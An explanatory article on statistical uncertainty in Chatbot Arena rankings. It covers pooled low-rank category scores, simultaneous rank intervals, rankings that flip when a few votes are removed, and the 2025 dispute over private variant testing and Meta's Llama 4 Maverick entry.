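| Creative writing | −30 | 50 | 0 | −20 |
| Instruction following | 15 | 35 | −10 | −40 |

Each category has a different order, but the rows are connected, so votes in other categories can help determine a model's score in a category where it has no votes. Suppose D has no votes in instruction following, while the votes on the other three models show that A leads C by 25 points and B leads C by 45. If a and b are the weights of the two abilities, then 80a − 30b = 25 and 40a + 50b = 45, so both weights are 0.5. D's gap to C must then be −40 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.5, or −30 points.

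The method would still put D 30 points behind C even if D's developer had trained it especially to follow instructions and the two models were really level.

For the Arena votes, Li and colleagues use rank 3. Ten separate fits have to estimate 29 gaps each, or 290 numbers, while a rank-3 matrix of the same size has only 108 free numbers. If the votes are spread evenly and the assumption holds, the average variance of the scores falls in about the same proportion, to 37% of its value under separate fits. This has the same effect as 2.7 times as many votes in every category, a useful gain but much smaller than the tenfold gain from fitting a single ranking to all ten.

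### From votes to corrected score gaps

Li and colleagues first split the votes at random into three similar parts, so that each step of the fit uses fresh votes. With one part they fit the whole matrix at once, choosing the scores that minimize

average misfit + λ × (sum of the matrix's singular values)

The misfit is the negative log-likelihood of the votes. The singular values measure the strength of the separate patterns that make up a matrix, and a matrix of rank 3 has exactly three nonzero ones. The penalty removes weak patterns unless the votes strongly support them, and λ sets how strong that support must be. The resulting scores are accurate on average, but a few of the 300 could be far off, and one bad score near the cutoff can change a category's top five.

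The next step corrects the scores one model at a time. It takes each category's weights from the strongest patterns of the joint fit and the opponents' scores from the same fit. This leaves only three unknown numbers for each model, its abilities, which a small logistic regression estimates from all the model's battles in another part of the votes. The last part of the votes is then used to re-estimate each category's weights, with the models' abilities held fixed. Multiplying abilities by weights gives the refined scores.

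Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, every refined score is very likely to be within the same distance ε of its true value. When this holds, the only models that can be wrongly included in or left out of a category's top K are those with true scores within 2ε of the cutoff, which lies halfway between the true scores in places K and K + 1. So the top K can be identified in a category with a wide gap at the cutoff, even if another category has a cluster of nearly equal models there.

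The refined scores still contain errors left over from the earlier steps, which makes their margins hard to calculate. Li and colleagues therefore repeat the fit several times, each time leaving out a different portion of the votes, and use the omitted votes to correct the gap between any two models:

corrected gap = fitted gap + average of [weight × (result − predicted chance)]

This works like an Elo update, in that a model's lead grows if it wins more of the omitted battles than the fit predicts. Each battle is weighted by how much information it gives about the gap being estimated. A battle between models 400 points apart gives only a third as much information as one between equally rated models. Because the categories share abilities, a coding battle can also affect a gap in mathematics. In large samples, no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance if the matrix has the assumed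 rank.

### Why a rank needs every gap at once

A model's rank in a category is 1 plus the number of models with higher scores. With 30 models, the rank depends on the signs of the 29 gaps between that model's score and the others, and a single wrong sign changes it. If each gap had its own 95% confidence interval and the errors were independent, all 29 intervals would contain the true gaps only 23% of the time.

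A claim about a rank needs simultaneous bands, which are intervals wide enough that all of them contain the true gaps at once 95% of the time. The simplest way to get them is to divide the permitted 5% error equally among the 29 gaps, so that each interval extends 3.13 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. This is wider than necessary because the errors in the 29 gaps are related. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had lucky votes in mathematics, it looks too good against all its rivals at once. When the models' scores have independent errors of equal size, 3.00 standard errors are enough.

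In real data, the errors are unequal and pooling makes them more correlated, so Li and colleagues find the multiple with the multiplier bootstrap. The correction formula gives each vote's effect on each gap. The computer draws one random number per vote from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and multiplies all of that vote's effects by it. It then sums the effects on each gap, divides each sum by the gap's standard error, and records the largest of the 29 results, ignoring signs. After many repetitions, the multiple for the bands is the value that 95% of these maxima fall below.

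Each vote must have the same random number for all 29 gaps. A vote for Gemini 2.5 Pro usually raises it relative to several rivals at once, and separate random numbers would erase that connection between the gaps.

Claims about more ranks need wider bands, but the width grows slowly. One model's ranks in all ten categories depend on 290 gaps, and the ranks of all models in all categories depend on 4,350. If the 5% chance of error is divided equally among the gaps, the bands must extend 3.76 standard errors either side in the first case and 4.39 in the second. The second case has 150 times as many gaps as a single rank, and its bands are 40% wider.

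### From bands to a verdict

The bands give a rank interval, the range of ranks that the votes leave open, by counting:

best rank = 1 + the number of rivals whose whole band is above the model

worst rank = the number of models − the number of rivals whose whole band is below it

For example, if a model M has five rivals and M's gap to each has a standard error of 10 points, the multiple for five gaps that share M's error is about 2.51. Each band therefore extends about 25 points to either side.

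| Rival | Rival's lead over M | Band | Place relative to M |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 15 to 65 | above |
| Q | 12 | −13 to 37 | unresolved |
| R | −5 | −30 to 20 | unresolved |
| S | −22 | −47 to 3 | unresolved |
| T | −60 | −85 to −35 | below |

M has the third-highest score, and its rank interval is 2 to 5. At the stated confidence, it is therefore in the top five but not first, and whether it is in the top two, three or four is unresolved. For any top-K set, a model can be in, out or unresolved. Separate 95% intervals, which extend about 20 points, would have placed S below M and therefore M in the top four, which the votes don't establish.

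Arena's rank spread uses the same kind of count but compares the models' own intervals instead of the gaps between them. Another shortcut is to apply the ordinary bootstrap to ranks instead of scores. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) tested this kind of shortcut on simulated benchmark scores. When no two models were equal, the intervals contained the true rank 98.4% of the time. When some models were tied, an interval had to include every rank the tied models shared, and the figure fell to 66.1%. This is because resampling starts from the order in the data, where equal models are ordered by accident. Intervals built from pairwise tests, with a correction for the number of tests, were right 98.4% of the time even with ties.

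A list of rank intervals also loses information. M's interval of 2 to 5 shows that one rival is above it, but not that P is that rival. *Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment in Large Language Models* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a diagram that represents all the orders still possible.

### Results on the Arena votes

To test their method, Li and colleagues drew random samples of the 81,150 votes and estimated the top five in each category, once with pooling and once with a separate fit per category. They compared both with a reference ranking that used all the votes. The error is the share of the estimated top five that isn't in the reference top five. Picking five of the 30 models at random would give an error of 0.83.

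| Share of votes used | Average votes per category | Error with pooling | Error with separate fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 162 | 0.577 | 0.654 |
| 5% | 406 | 0.463 | 0.528 |
| 10% | 812 | 0.364 | 0.427 |
| 20% | 1,623 | 0.294 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 4,058 | 0.221 | 0.198 |

At 2% of the votes, pooling gets 2.9 of the five models wrong and separate fits get 3.3 wrong, so neither list is very useful. Interpolating between the rows shows that pooling does as well as separate fits would with about 1.6 times as many votes at 5% and 10%, and about 1.3 times as many at 20%. At 50%, pooling does slightly worse than separate fits.

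Separate fits are a weak baseline for judging pooling when votes are this sparse. With 162 votes in a category, the average model has 11 battles, few enough that some models can get infinite scores. In simulations with 50 models and only 80 votes per category, Li and colleagues found that the total error of separate fits was almost a hundred times that of pooling. Limiting extreme scores would remove some of that error without pooling.

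Li and colleagues compared their low-rank method only with separate fits for each category. Comparing it with one overall ranking used for every category would be more useful. At 2% of the votes, that ranking would use 108 votes per model, while each separate fit uses 11. It might be as accurate as the low-rank method, in which case the gain would come from having more votes and not from modeling the differences between categories.

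They also calculated rank intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is first in mathematics in the reference ranking. The table shows how often each method established that the model is in the top ten in mathematics, and how many places its rank interval covered on average. The last two columns cover all ten categories, using bands wide enough to hold in all of them at once. These columns give the share of cases in which the method could determine whether the model was in the top ten.

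| Share of votes used | Top ten in mathematics, pooled / separate | Width of interval, pooled / separate | Decided in all categories, pooled | Decided in all categories, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% / 0% | 15.9 / 21.6 | 22% | 4% |
| 30% | 50% / 16% | 11.6 / 16.3 | 43% | 12% |
| 50% | 52% / 32% | 10.5 / 12.1 | 74% | 27% |
| 100% | 100% / 100% | 7.4 / 6.1 | 87% | 61% |

Even with all the votes, the rank interval in mathematics is 6 to 7 places wide. The votes establish that the highest-scoring model is in the top ten, but not that it's in the top five. Pooling also gives a wider interval here than fitting the category separately. It helps more when the claim covers all ten categories. In the category labeled "analytical", separate fits never placed Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top ten, while pooled fits did so every time with the full votes, though that result depends heavily on votes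 about other kinds of prompts.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is also an easy case, because it is in the top three of the reference ranking in all ten categories. Many more verdicts would stay unresolved for models near tenth place. Li and colleagues ran simulations with 50 models and 320 votes per category. For models picked at random, they could correctly determine whether the model was in the top ten 29% of the time with pooling, compared with 8% with separate fits. The average rank interval covered 37 of the 50 places with pooling and 45 without.

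### How the reference affects the comparison

Li and colleagues estimated the "true" ranks in the Arena tests by fitting each category separately to all its votes, so the scores behind those ranks have margins of about 29 points themselves. Using these ranks as the reference also favors separate fits, because those fits use some of the same votes and so share some of the reference's chance errors.

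This effect can explain why pooling seems to do worse at 50%. If the chance variance of a reference score is 1, a separate fit to half the votes has a variance of 2. But its measured distance from the reference has a variance of only 1, because its votes are also half of the votes behind the reference. If the low-rank assumption is exactly right, pooling keeps 37% of the chance variance, so the pooled scores have a true variance of only 0.74. Their measured distance from the reference also has a variance of 1, with 0.37 coming from the choice of votes and 0.63 from errors that pooling removes but the reference still contains.

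By this rough calculation, the two methods would tie at 50% even if pooling were much more accurate. The measured errors, 0.221 and 0.198, are close to a tie. Pooling's small disadvantage could mean that some categories have real peculiarities, or that splitting the votes reduces accuracy somewhat. A fairer test would fit both methods to half the votes and compare how well they predict the other half.

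Every trial with the full votes uses the same data, so the 100% in mathematics is one result repeated 200 times. Separate fits also reproduce the reference exactly, so their rank intervals must contain the reference ranks. For pooling, 95.8% of the intervals across the ten categories contained the reference rank. The theoretical guarantee is stronger, because it requires all ten intervals to be right together at least 95% of the time in large samples. If no two misses occurred in the same trial, all ten were right in only 58% of trials.

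The choice of rank 3 also comes from the reference. Li and colleagues chose it because three patterns account for more than 94% of the sum of squared scores, which someone with only 2% of the votes couldn't have calculated. If scores are typically 60 points from the average, the remaining 6% still corresponds to deviations of about 15 points, since the square root of 0.06 is about a quarter. The standard error of a reference score is also about 15 points, so the remainder could be noise, real differences between categories, or both.

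Pooling will hide most of any real differences that the shared abilities don't explain. Suppose one model is 40 points better in one category than those abilities imply. In a matrix of this size, a rank-3 fit keeps on average about 36% of such an isolated deviation, or 14 points. More votes don't restore the rest, and neither does the later correction of the gaps, which allows only changes compatible with rank 3. Patterns that several models share survive much better. For example, the advantage in mathematics of models that reason at length could be one of the three abilities.

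The simultaneous bands do not reveal this, because they are calculated on the assumption that the rank is right. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a different wrong assumption. They simulated AI judges of unequal reliability and fitted a Bradley-Terry model that treated them all alike. As the number of comparisons grew, the confidence intervals narrowed around biased estimates and so contained the true scores less often.

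The theory also assumes that all categories and pairs of models have roughly similar numbers of votes, and that the chance of drawing each pair is known. Neither assumption quite holds on Arena. The companion paper notes that popular leading models have many more battles than weak or new ones, and that visitors' interests determine the mix of prompts.

### Rankings for a single prompt

Each category ranking also averages over narrower topics, some of which receive few votes. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that queries in SQL, a database language, make up only 0.6% of Arena's prompts. They estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, which means collecting roughly 500,000 to 830,000 votes across all topics.

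Frick and colleagues instead trained a language model to read a prompt and predict a Bradley-Terry score for each of 130 models on that prompt. They replaced the layer that normally predicts the next word with one that produces scores, and trained the result on up to 1.5 million votes. This is also a form of pooling, since similar prompts get similar rankings, but it relies on the text of the prompts rather than a fixed list of categories.

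On 41,507 votes held out of training, the method predicted winners better than the overall ranking did. Its improvement over the overall ranking was several times as large as the overall ranking's improvement over guessing. The method can also produce a category ranking by combining its predictions for many prompts. In mathematics and in Chinese, rankings from 100 to 250 prompts came close to the best match one could expect with a ranking based on actual votes. Those prompts need no votes of their own, but the predictions depend on the 1.5 million training votes, so this doesn't mean that 250 votes can establish a ranking.

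Frick and colleagues also ran a test with new votes in January 2025, when they put a router on Arena that sent each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. Its best version scored 1,389, while the strongest single model available to it scored 1,364. Chance patterns in the old votes couldn't have produced that lead, so the differences between prompts must be partly real and predictable. The size of the lead is less certain, because four versions shared 8,616 battles, which gives each a margin of about 15 points, and the best of the four was probably lucky. But all four beat the strongest single model, which a router can do even if many of its rankings for individual prompts are wrong.

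In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) calculated rank intervals for different kinds of prompts. They used ten models from the same 2025 release and ten prompt tags, such as mathematics, code and specificity. A prompt can have more than one tag, and each model's score is a baseline plus an effect for every tag the prompt has. They derived the intervals from simultaneous confidence bands on the gaps between models' scores, as Li and colleagues did, but without the low-rank assumption.

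For a prompt tagged only as mathematics, Qwen-Max ranks first, Grok-4 second and ChatGPT-4o third, all with rank intervals of 1 to 7. Six of the ten models could be first. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 ranks seventh, with an interval of 2 to 10. On Arena's own mathematics ranking of November 2026, o3 is well ahead of ChatGPT-4o, which is consistent with the wide intervals. Prompts tagged only as mathematics are probably also unusual, since most mathematics prompts involve problem solving or technical accuracy too.

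A few of the intervals are very narrow. Grok-4's interval contains only first place for prompts tagged only with specificity, and only last place among the ten models for a combination of six tags that represents complex coding. But the single-tag results alone include 100 intervals, each with its own 95% confidence, so about five of them should miss the true rank. Neuhof and Benjamini note that this kind of guarantee doesn't hold for results that someone selects after seeing the ranking.

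Avelar Menendez and colleagues also let the ranking change with prompt length, using five models and an older release of about 55,000 votes. For prompts shorter than 14 tokens (words or pieces of words), one version of GPT-4 is clearly first and Vicuna-7b clearly last. Above 1,127 tokens, each of the five models could have any rank. They model each score as a straight-line function of prompt length, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error for a long prompt.

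Someone choosing a model may have a task that fits none of the existing categories. Neuhof and Benjamini treat this as a separate problem and predict a model's rank in a new category from its rank intervals in the known ones. With ten known categories, their method reaches its highest confidence only if the prediction spans at least the best rank in any of the ten intervals to the worst. If each interval has 95% confidence, that prediction has a guaranteed confidence of about 77%.

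ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are the steadiest of the ten models, ranking in the top five for every tag. Applying this rule to the ten tags gives both models a predicted range of 1 to 9 for a new kind of prompt. Even this range assumes that the new prompts resemble a random draw from the same population as the ten tags.

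## Removing two votes to change the top model

Rank intervals, like confidence intervals, are calculated as if the votes were a random sample. But Arena's visitors are not a random sample of a model's future users, and some of their votes are mistakes. Huang and colleagues therefore ask whether removing a very small set of votes would change which models are in the top K. If so, the ranking may not hold for people and prompts that differ slightly from those in the data.

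In one file of Arena votes, two votes were enough to change first place. The file dates from 2024 and contains 57,477 votes on 64 language models. GPT-4-1106-preview was first and GPT-4-0125-preview second, two OpenAI models from November 2023 and January 2024. When Huang and colleagues removed two of the second model's losses, 0.003% of the votes, it moved into first place. (Their paper gives the original order both ways, but removing a model's losses can only help it, so GPT-4-1106-preview must have been first.)

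### How the method finds the votes

Nobody can test every possible set of votes. There are more than 10^194 ways to choose 57 votes from a file of this size, according to *Study* (2026), an MIT News article about the research. Huang and colleagues use a shortcut from *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020), which Broderick, Giordano and Meager developed for studies in economics. Every vote starts with a weight of 1, and removing it lowers that weight to 0. The method calculates how fast the gap between two models' scores changes as a vote's weight begins to fall, and assumes that the rate stays constant until the weight reaches 0. This first-order approximation needs only one fit of the Bradley-Terry model instead of a new fit for every vote.

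For a single model's score, the approximation amounts to

effect of a vote ≈ sensitivity × (result − predicted chance of winning)

As in the Elo formula, the result is 1 or 0, so surprising results have the largest effects. The sensitivity falls as the model gets more votes. For a model with N decisive votes against well-measured opponents of similar strength, it is about 695/N Arena points. The average model in the 2024 file has about 1,800 votes. Ignoring ties, one loss to an equal opponent lowers such a model's score by about 0.19 points, and one loss to an opponent it had a 90% chance of beating lowers it by about 0.35.

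To test a top-K set, the method pairs a model inside the set with one outside it and finds the votes that contribute most to their order. It then removes those votes and refits the Bradley-Terry model exactly to check whether the order reverses. It starts with the closest pair and stops at the first reversal, because one swap is enough to change the set.

Huang and colleagues confirmed every reported reversal by refitting the ranking without the selected votes, and first place changed in all nine data sets they examined. When the search finds no reversal, one may still be possible, because several votes can have a large joint effect even if each seems unimportant alone. The reported numbers are therefore upper limits, and removing fewer votes might also change first place.

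### The two votes

One of the two visitors had asked how to write Python classes that people can install with pip, a standard installer for Python software. The visitor preferred an unfinished answer from Vicuna-13b, a much weaker model, to GPT-4's. The other asked for creative C++ projects for a student's CV and preferred a list of mostly general AI projects from StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which rated GPT-4's answer clearly better each time. Tamara Broderick, the senior author, told MIT News that the voters may have clicked on the wrong answer or not paid attention.

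The two votes may well have been mistakes, but the method would pick out votes like these even if mistakes were rare. It selects surprising losses, and a model with a 90% chance of winning still loses one battle in ten. It also removes only votes that support the current order, which can be losses of the lower model or wins of the higher one. GPT-4-1106-preview presumably had some surprising losses too, and removing those could restore the original order.

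Huang and colleagues made tenth-ranked Gemini Pro and eleventh-ranked Mixtral-8x7B swap places by removing a single vote for Gemini Pro in a battle between the two. They had to remove three votes to change the top five and 29 to change the top three. The number needed depends on the gap between the models on either side of the cutoff.

### How close the two models were

Huang and colleagues also removed 1% of the votes at random and repeated this 100 times. The same model stayed first in 77% of the trials. In the other eight data sets, it stayed first every time.

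The 77% can be used to roughly estimate GPT-4-1106-preview's lead. Removing a random 1% of the votes typically shifts the gap between two scores by a tenth of its standard error. Since shifts this small reversed the order in 23% of trials, the lead must have been only about 0.07 standard errors. In an ordinary bootstrap of the whole file, the two models would swap places about 47% of the time. The confidence intervals would have shown this near-tie without a search for influential votes.

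The 0.003% figure also makes the ranking look more fragile than it was, because most of the 57,477 votes involved neither model. Two votes are about 0.1% of the 1,800 that involved an average model. Removing two surprising losses would raise that model's score by about 0.7 points, but the score's margin of error is about 16 points.

The leader was harder to displace once its close rivals were gone. Changing first place took 38 removals without the second-place model's battles, and 63 without the models in second to fifth place. Huang and colleagues still call this remarkably sensitive, since 63 votes are only 0.11% of the file. But a challenger with 1,800 votes would gain roughly 12 to 22 points from the removal of 63 losses. A lead of that size could still be within the margin of error, which is about 23 points for the gap between two average models.

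### When the intervals look safe

Worst-case removal is more informative when the confidence interval excludes zero. The three cases below use invented votes. In the lopsided case, models A and B are never compared directly, but each has 1,000 battles against a weak model, C. A loses two and B loses twelve.

| Case | Votes | A's lead, in Arena points | 95% interval | Removals that put B ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
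| Near-tie: A beats B 501 to 499 | 1,000 | 0.7 | −21 to 22 | 3 (0.3%) |
| Lopsided: A and B each play C | 2,000 | 313 | 53 to 574 | 11 (0.55%) |
| Large sample: A beats B 502,000 to 498,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.4 | 0.7 to 2.1 | 4,001 (0.4%) |

This near-tie is like the one between the two GPT-4 models. Three votes can reverse the order, but the interval already includes zero, so a careful reader would not have concluded that A was better.

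In the lopsided case, the interval is far from zero, but the result depends on B's few losses. Suppose one visitor who disliked B's tone cast eleven of the twelve votes against it. Those votes are closer to one opinion than to eleven, so the interval is too narrow. Inspecting the influential votes could reveal this problem, which can't be detected from the interval alone.

In the large sample, the ranking doesn't depend on a handful of votes, but removing a small percentage of the votes is still enough to reverse it. In direct battles between two nearly equal models, erasing each point of the lead requires removing about 0.29% of the votes. This percentage stays the same as votes accumulate, even though the confidence interval narrows.

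Broderick and colleagues express this as a general rule. Removing a given share of the data can overturn a result, according to the approximation, if

lead / noise ≤ shape

The noise is the standard error multiplied by the square root of the number of observations, so it doesn't shrink in larger samples. The shape depends on how unevenly influence is spread over the observations. For direct battles between evenly matched models, the noise is about 347 Arena points and the shape is the share of votes removed. Removing 1% of the votes can therefore overturn a lead of up to about 3.5 points.

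In one of their examples from economics, a study of small loans to 16,500 Mexican households, removing one household changed the estimated effect on business profit from −4.55 dollars to +0.4. The original standard error was 5.88, so the sign was already unclear. But in another example, a study of Medicaid in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the data could reverse some estimates that looked very precise.

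When removing a few votes changes the top model, the order depends on the sample representing future users almost exactly. The ranking may still be right, and new votes might not change it. But if a slightly different mix of visitors could plausibly shift 1% of the votes one way, a three-point lead is weak evidence that users prefer the leading model, even with a million votes.

### Crowds, experts and AI judges

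Huang and colleagues ran the same test on other boards, all of them historical collections rather than today's Arena rankings. The last column below gives the number of removals that changed the set of models sharing first place under Arena's former method, which allowed ties when models' intervals overlapped.

| Board | Who judged | Votes | Removals to change the top model | Removals to change the set in first place |
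|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 75 |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 |
| WebDev Arena (web development) | Visitors | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 |
| MT-bench | AI | 2,400 | 40 (1.7%) | 40 |
| MT-bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 |

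One GPT-4 model led the other by less than a tenth of a standard error, so the two must have shared first place under the former method. Removing two votes would have changed their scores slightly, but not their published rank. It took 29 removals to bring another model into the tie. On Search Arena, the set of models sharing first place was easier to change than the top model, because a model can join a tie without overtaking the leader.

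MT-bench, on which GPT-4 led Claude-v1, was the most stable of these boards. It uses 80 carefully designed questions, and its 58 human judges were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert judges and the questions made it more robust. The table is only weak evidence that the experts helped, because MT-bench's ranking by AI judges was also far more stable than any crowdsourced ranking. MT-bench also compares only six models, so each has fewer close rivals, and removing close rivals made Chatbot Arena more stable too.

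Rankings from AI judges were not consistently harder or easier to change than rankings from people. On Chatbot Arena, the AI judges' top model was a little harder to displace than the visitors' choice, while on MT-bench it was easier to displace than the experts' choice. Fragility does not prove that the judges were careless, because rankings that don't depend on votes can be fragile too. When Huang and colleagues ranked basketball teams by the results of 109,892 NBA games, removing 17 games (0.016%) changed the top team.

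The exact counts depend on the analysis. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) retested five of the seven boards. Changing the top model took five removals on Chatbot Arena instead of two, and 92 on MT-bench with expert judges, the same as before. For WebDev Arena, the paper reports 179 removals instead of 18, but also that reversing 12 votes was enough. Reversing a vote has at most twice the effect of removing a surprising one, so the search probably missed a much smaller set of removals.

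Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tested a stricter reversal, in which the lower model's whole confidence interval had to end up above the other's. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. When they removed one model from the Chatbot Arena file, along with its 6.2% of the votes, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. On MT-bench, removing one model took away 30% of the votes but changed no ranks among the rest.

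### What follows for categories

Neither team tested Arena's rankings by prompt category, so the effect on those rankings is an inference. Suppose A leads B by 10 points overall, with 10,000 direct votes between them. Reversing that lead would take the removal of about 290 votes for A. In a category with the same lead but a tenth of the votes, it would take about 29. The percentage is the same, but 29 votes could come from a few visitors with unusual tastes, or from one person who votes often.

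Percentages can even make a small category's ranking look secure. With few votes, chance spreads the estimated scores further apart, so reversing the top two may require removing a larger share of the votes even though their order is less certain. In the tennis ranking that Huang and colleagues tested, changing the top player required removing 2.2% of the matches, a larger share than on any of the crowdsourced boards. But the ranking used only 278 matches among ten players, so each score has a margin of error of roughly 90 points.

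The same arithmetic applies to Arena's mathematics ranking of November 22, 2026, where first and second place were 7 points apart. If the second-place model had about 1,600 mathematics votes, removing 18 to 32 of its losses would put it first, depending on how surprising those losses were. That is at most about 0.004% of the category's votes. This gap is also well within the margin of error.

A single mistaken vote also affects a category ranking more than the overall ranking, because the category has fewer votes. Both of the votes that decided first place in the 2024 file were on programming prompts. In a coding ranking with a quarter of the votes, each would have moved GPT-4-0125-preview's score about four times as far.

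## Private testing and uneven sampling: the 2025 dispute over Arena

Companies can deliberately influence their models' Arena scores, for instance by testing many versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that Arena's practices favored a few large companies in this and other ways. Arena disputed many of the paper's numbers in a published reply but promised several changes.

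Both sides had an interest in the outcome. The paper discloses that most of its authors worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks. Arena sells evaluations, including to companies it ranks, and these sales were bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

### The private tests

A policy that LMSYS (2024) published in March 2024 allowed companies to test an unreleased model under an anonymous label, learn its score privately and withdraw it. To identify these companies, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had made them. They attributed 27 private models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 in the ranking for models that handle images. The attributions depend on the models' own answers,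 so some could be wrong.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* called this an unstated policy that favored a few companies. Arena replied that the policy had been public for a year and that any company could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity for. The 2024 policy did allow private tests and withdrawals, but Arena also promised to "explicitly state" that companies may test several variants, and it added that sentence in May 2025. Arena also counted nine private tests for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But Cohere did not learn that others were testing several variants until it questioned Arena in late 2024. The abstract of the paper's NeurIPS version keeps the main findings but no longer names the companies.

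### How choosing the best score inflates it

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants and publishes only the highest score. Each score contains some chance error, and the highest one probably belongs to a variant that was lucky. If the errors follow a bell curve, the published score will be too high by an average of

expected excess = m × standard error

where m is 0.56 for the best of two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With n votes, a variant's standard error is about 347/√n Arena points.

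| Votes per variant | Excess, best of 2 | Excess, best of 10 | Excess, best of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4 | 10 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 17 | 22 |
| 237 | 13 | 35 | 45 |
| 79 | 22 | 60 | 78 |

The last two rows show how many mathematics votes a variant would have out of 3,000 or 1,000 total votes if 7.9% were on mathematics, as in November 2026. The excess is this large only if the developer picks the variant with the best mathematics score. If it picks by overall score, the expected excess in mathematics is the same as the overall excess, for example 10 points for the best of ten variants with 3,000 votes each. The risk is therefore greatest for specialized models, such as a coding model whose developer chooses among variants by coding score.

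A company can also benefit from luck by advertising its model's best category, even if it tests no variants. If a model is equally good in ten categories of equal size, its highest category score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average.

Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing. Their paper reports about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that they drew scores from a bell curve whose width they had chosen arbitrarily, and that this width determined the result. Arena's own simulation, which started from real votes, gave about 11 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. An appendix to the Singh paper gives 17.7 points for the same case, but it uses an approximation that is somewhat too high, and the formula above gives 14. For equally good variants, the two sides' estimates therefore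 differ by only a few points.

The larger figures require variants that really differ. For the best of 20 to score 50 points above average, the scores must have a standard deviation of about 27 points, four times the chance error at 3,000 votes. Only about 3 of the 50 points would then be luck, so Arena's voters would really prefer the chosen variant. Arena defended this kind of selection in *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, arguing that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job." That is reasonable for someone choosing between released models, but a developer that tests 27 variants will usually find one that voters like better than the single entry of an equally capable developer, which makes the ranking a less fair comparison of companies.

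Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on Arena itself by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that handles images, in March 2025. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. Arena was right, since two identical models with margins of about 21 points will differ by 12 points on average. But the paper argues that a developer benefits from this kind of noise if it can hide the lower score. They also entered two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

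### When fresh votes remove the excess

Votes cast after a model's release don't have this bias, because the developer chose the variant before seeing them. If the published score uses only these votes, the excess disappears. If Arena combines them with the private votes, the share of the excess that remains equals the private votes' share of the total. With 3,000 private votes and 2,000 post-release votes, 60% of the excess remains. For the best of 27 variants, that is about 8 of the original 13 points, or 27 of 45 if the developer chose by mathematics score. With 20,000 post-release votes, less than 2 of the 13 points would remain.

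Arena replied that the bias "quickly goes to zero" as new votes arrive, meaning that the new votes dilute it. In May 2025, LMArena began labeling a model's score "provisional" if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label stayed until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. In September 2025, LMArena replaced this with a "preliminary" label for every model first tested anonymously, which stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes. Arena doesn't define "enough" in its current policy or promise to drop the private votes afterward.

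LMArena has dropped earlier votes at least once. According to its changelog, on July 12, 2026, it changed Claude Fable 5's scores in four rankings, including the one for code, to use only votes from July 1 onward.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Fresh votes on the tested model don't help if the developer releases a different one. In April 2025, an "experimental" version of Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Arena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta released a different version to the public. LMArena said the experimental version was customized "to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Willison also shows that Meta's launch announcement had advertised a score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version". Arena didn't specifically forbid custom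 versions at the time, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The model's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked below older models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro (Wiggers, *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*).

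Luck alone probably does not explain the fall from second place to below those models. If 27 equally good variants each received 3,000 votes, the top scorer would gain only about 13 points by chance. Voters probably preferred the experimental version's answers, and more votes would have confirmed its high rank. It was a mistake to treat that rank as evidence about the released model.

### Unequal battles and access to prompts

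Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google's 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%, and the 41 fully open-source models had received 8.9%. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because the paper's open-weight and open-source models together received 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. These models made up about half of the 243 studied, so the average proprietary model had about 1.7 times as much data as the average open one.

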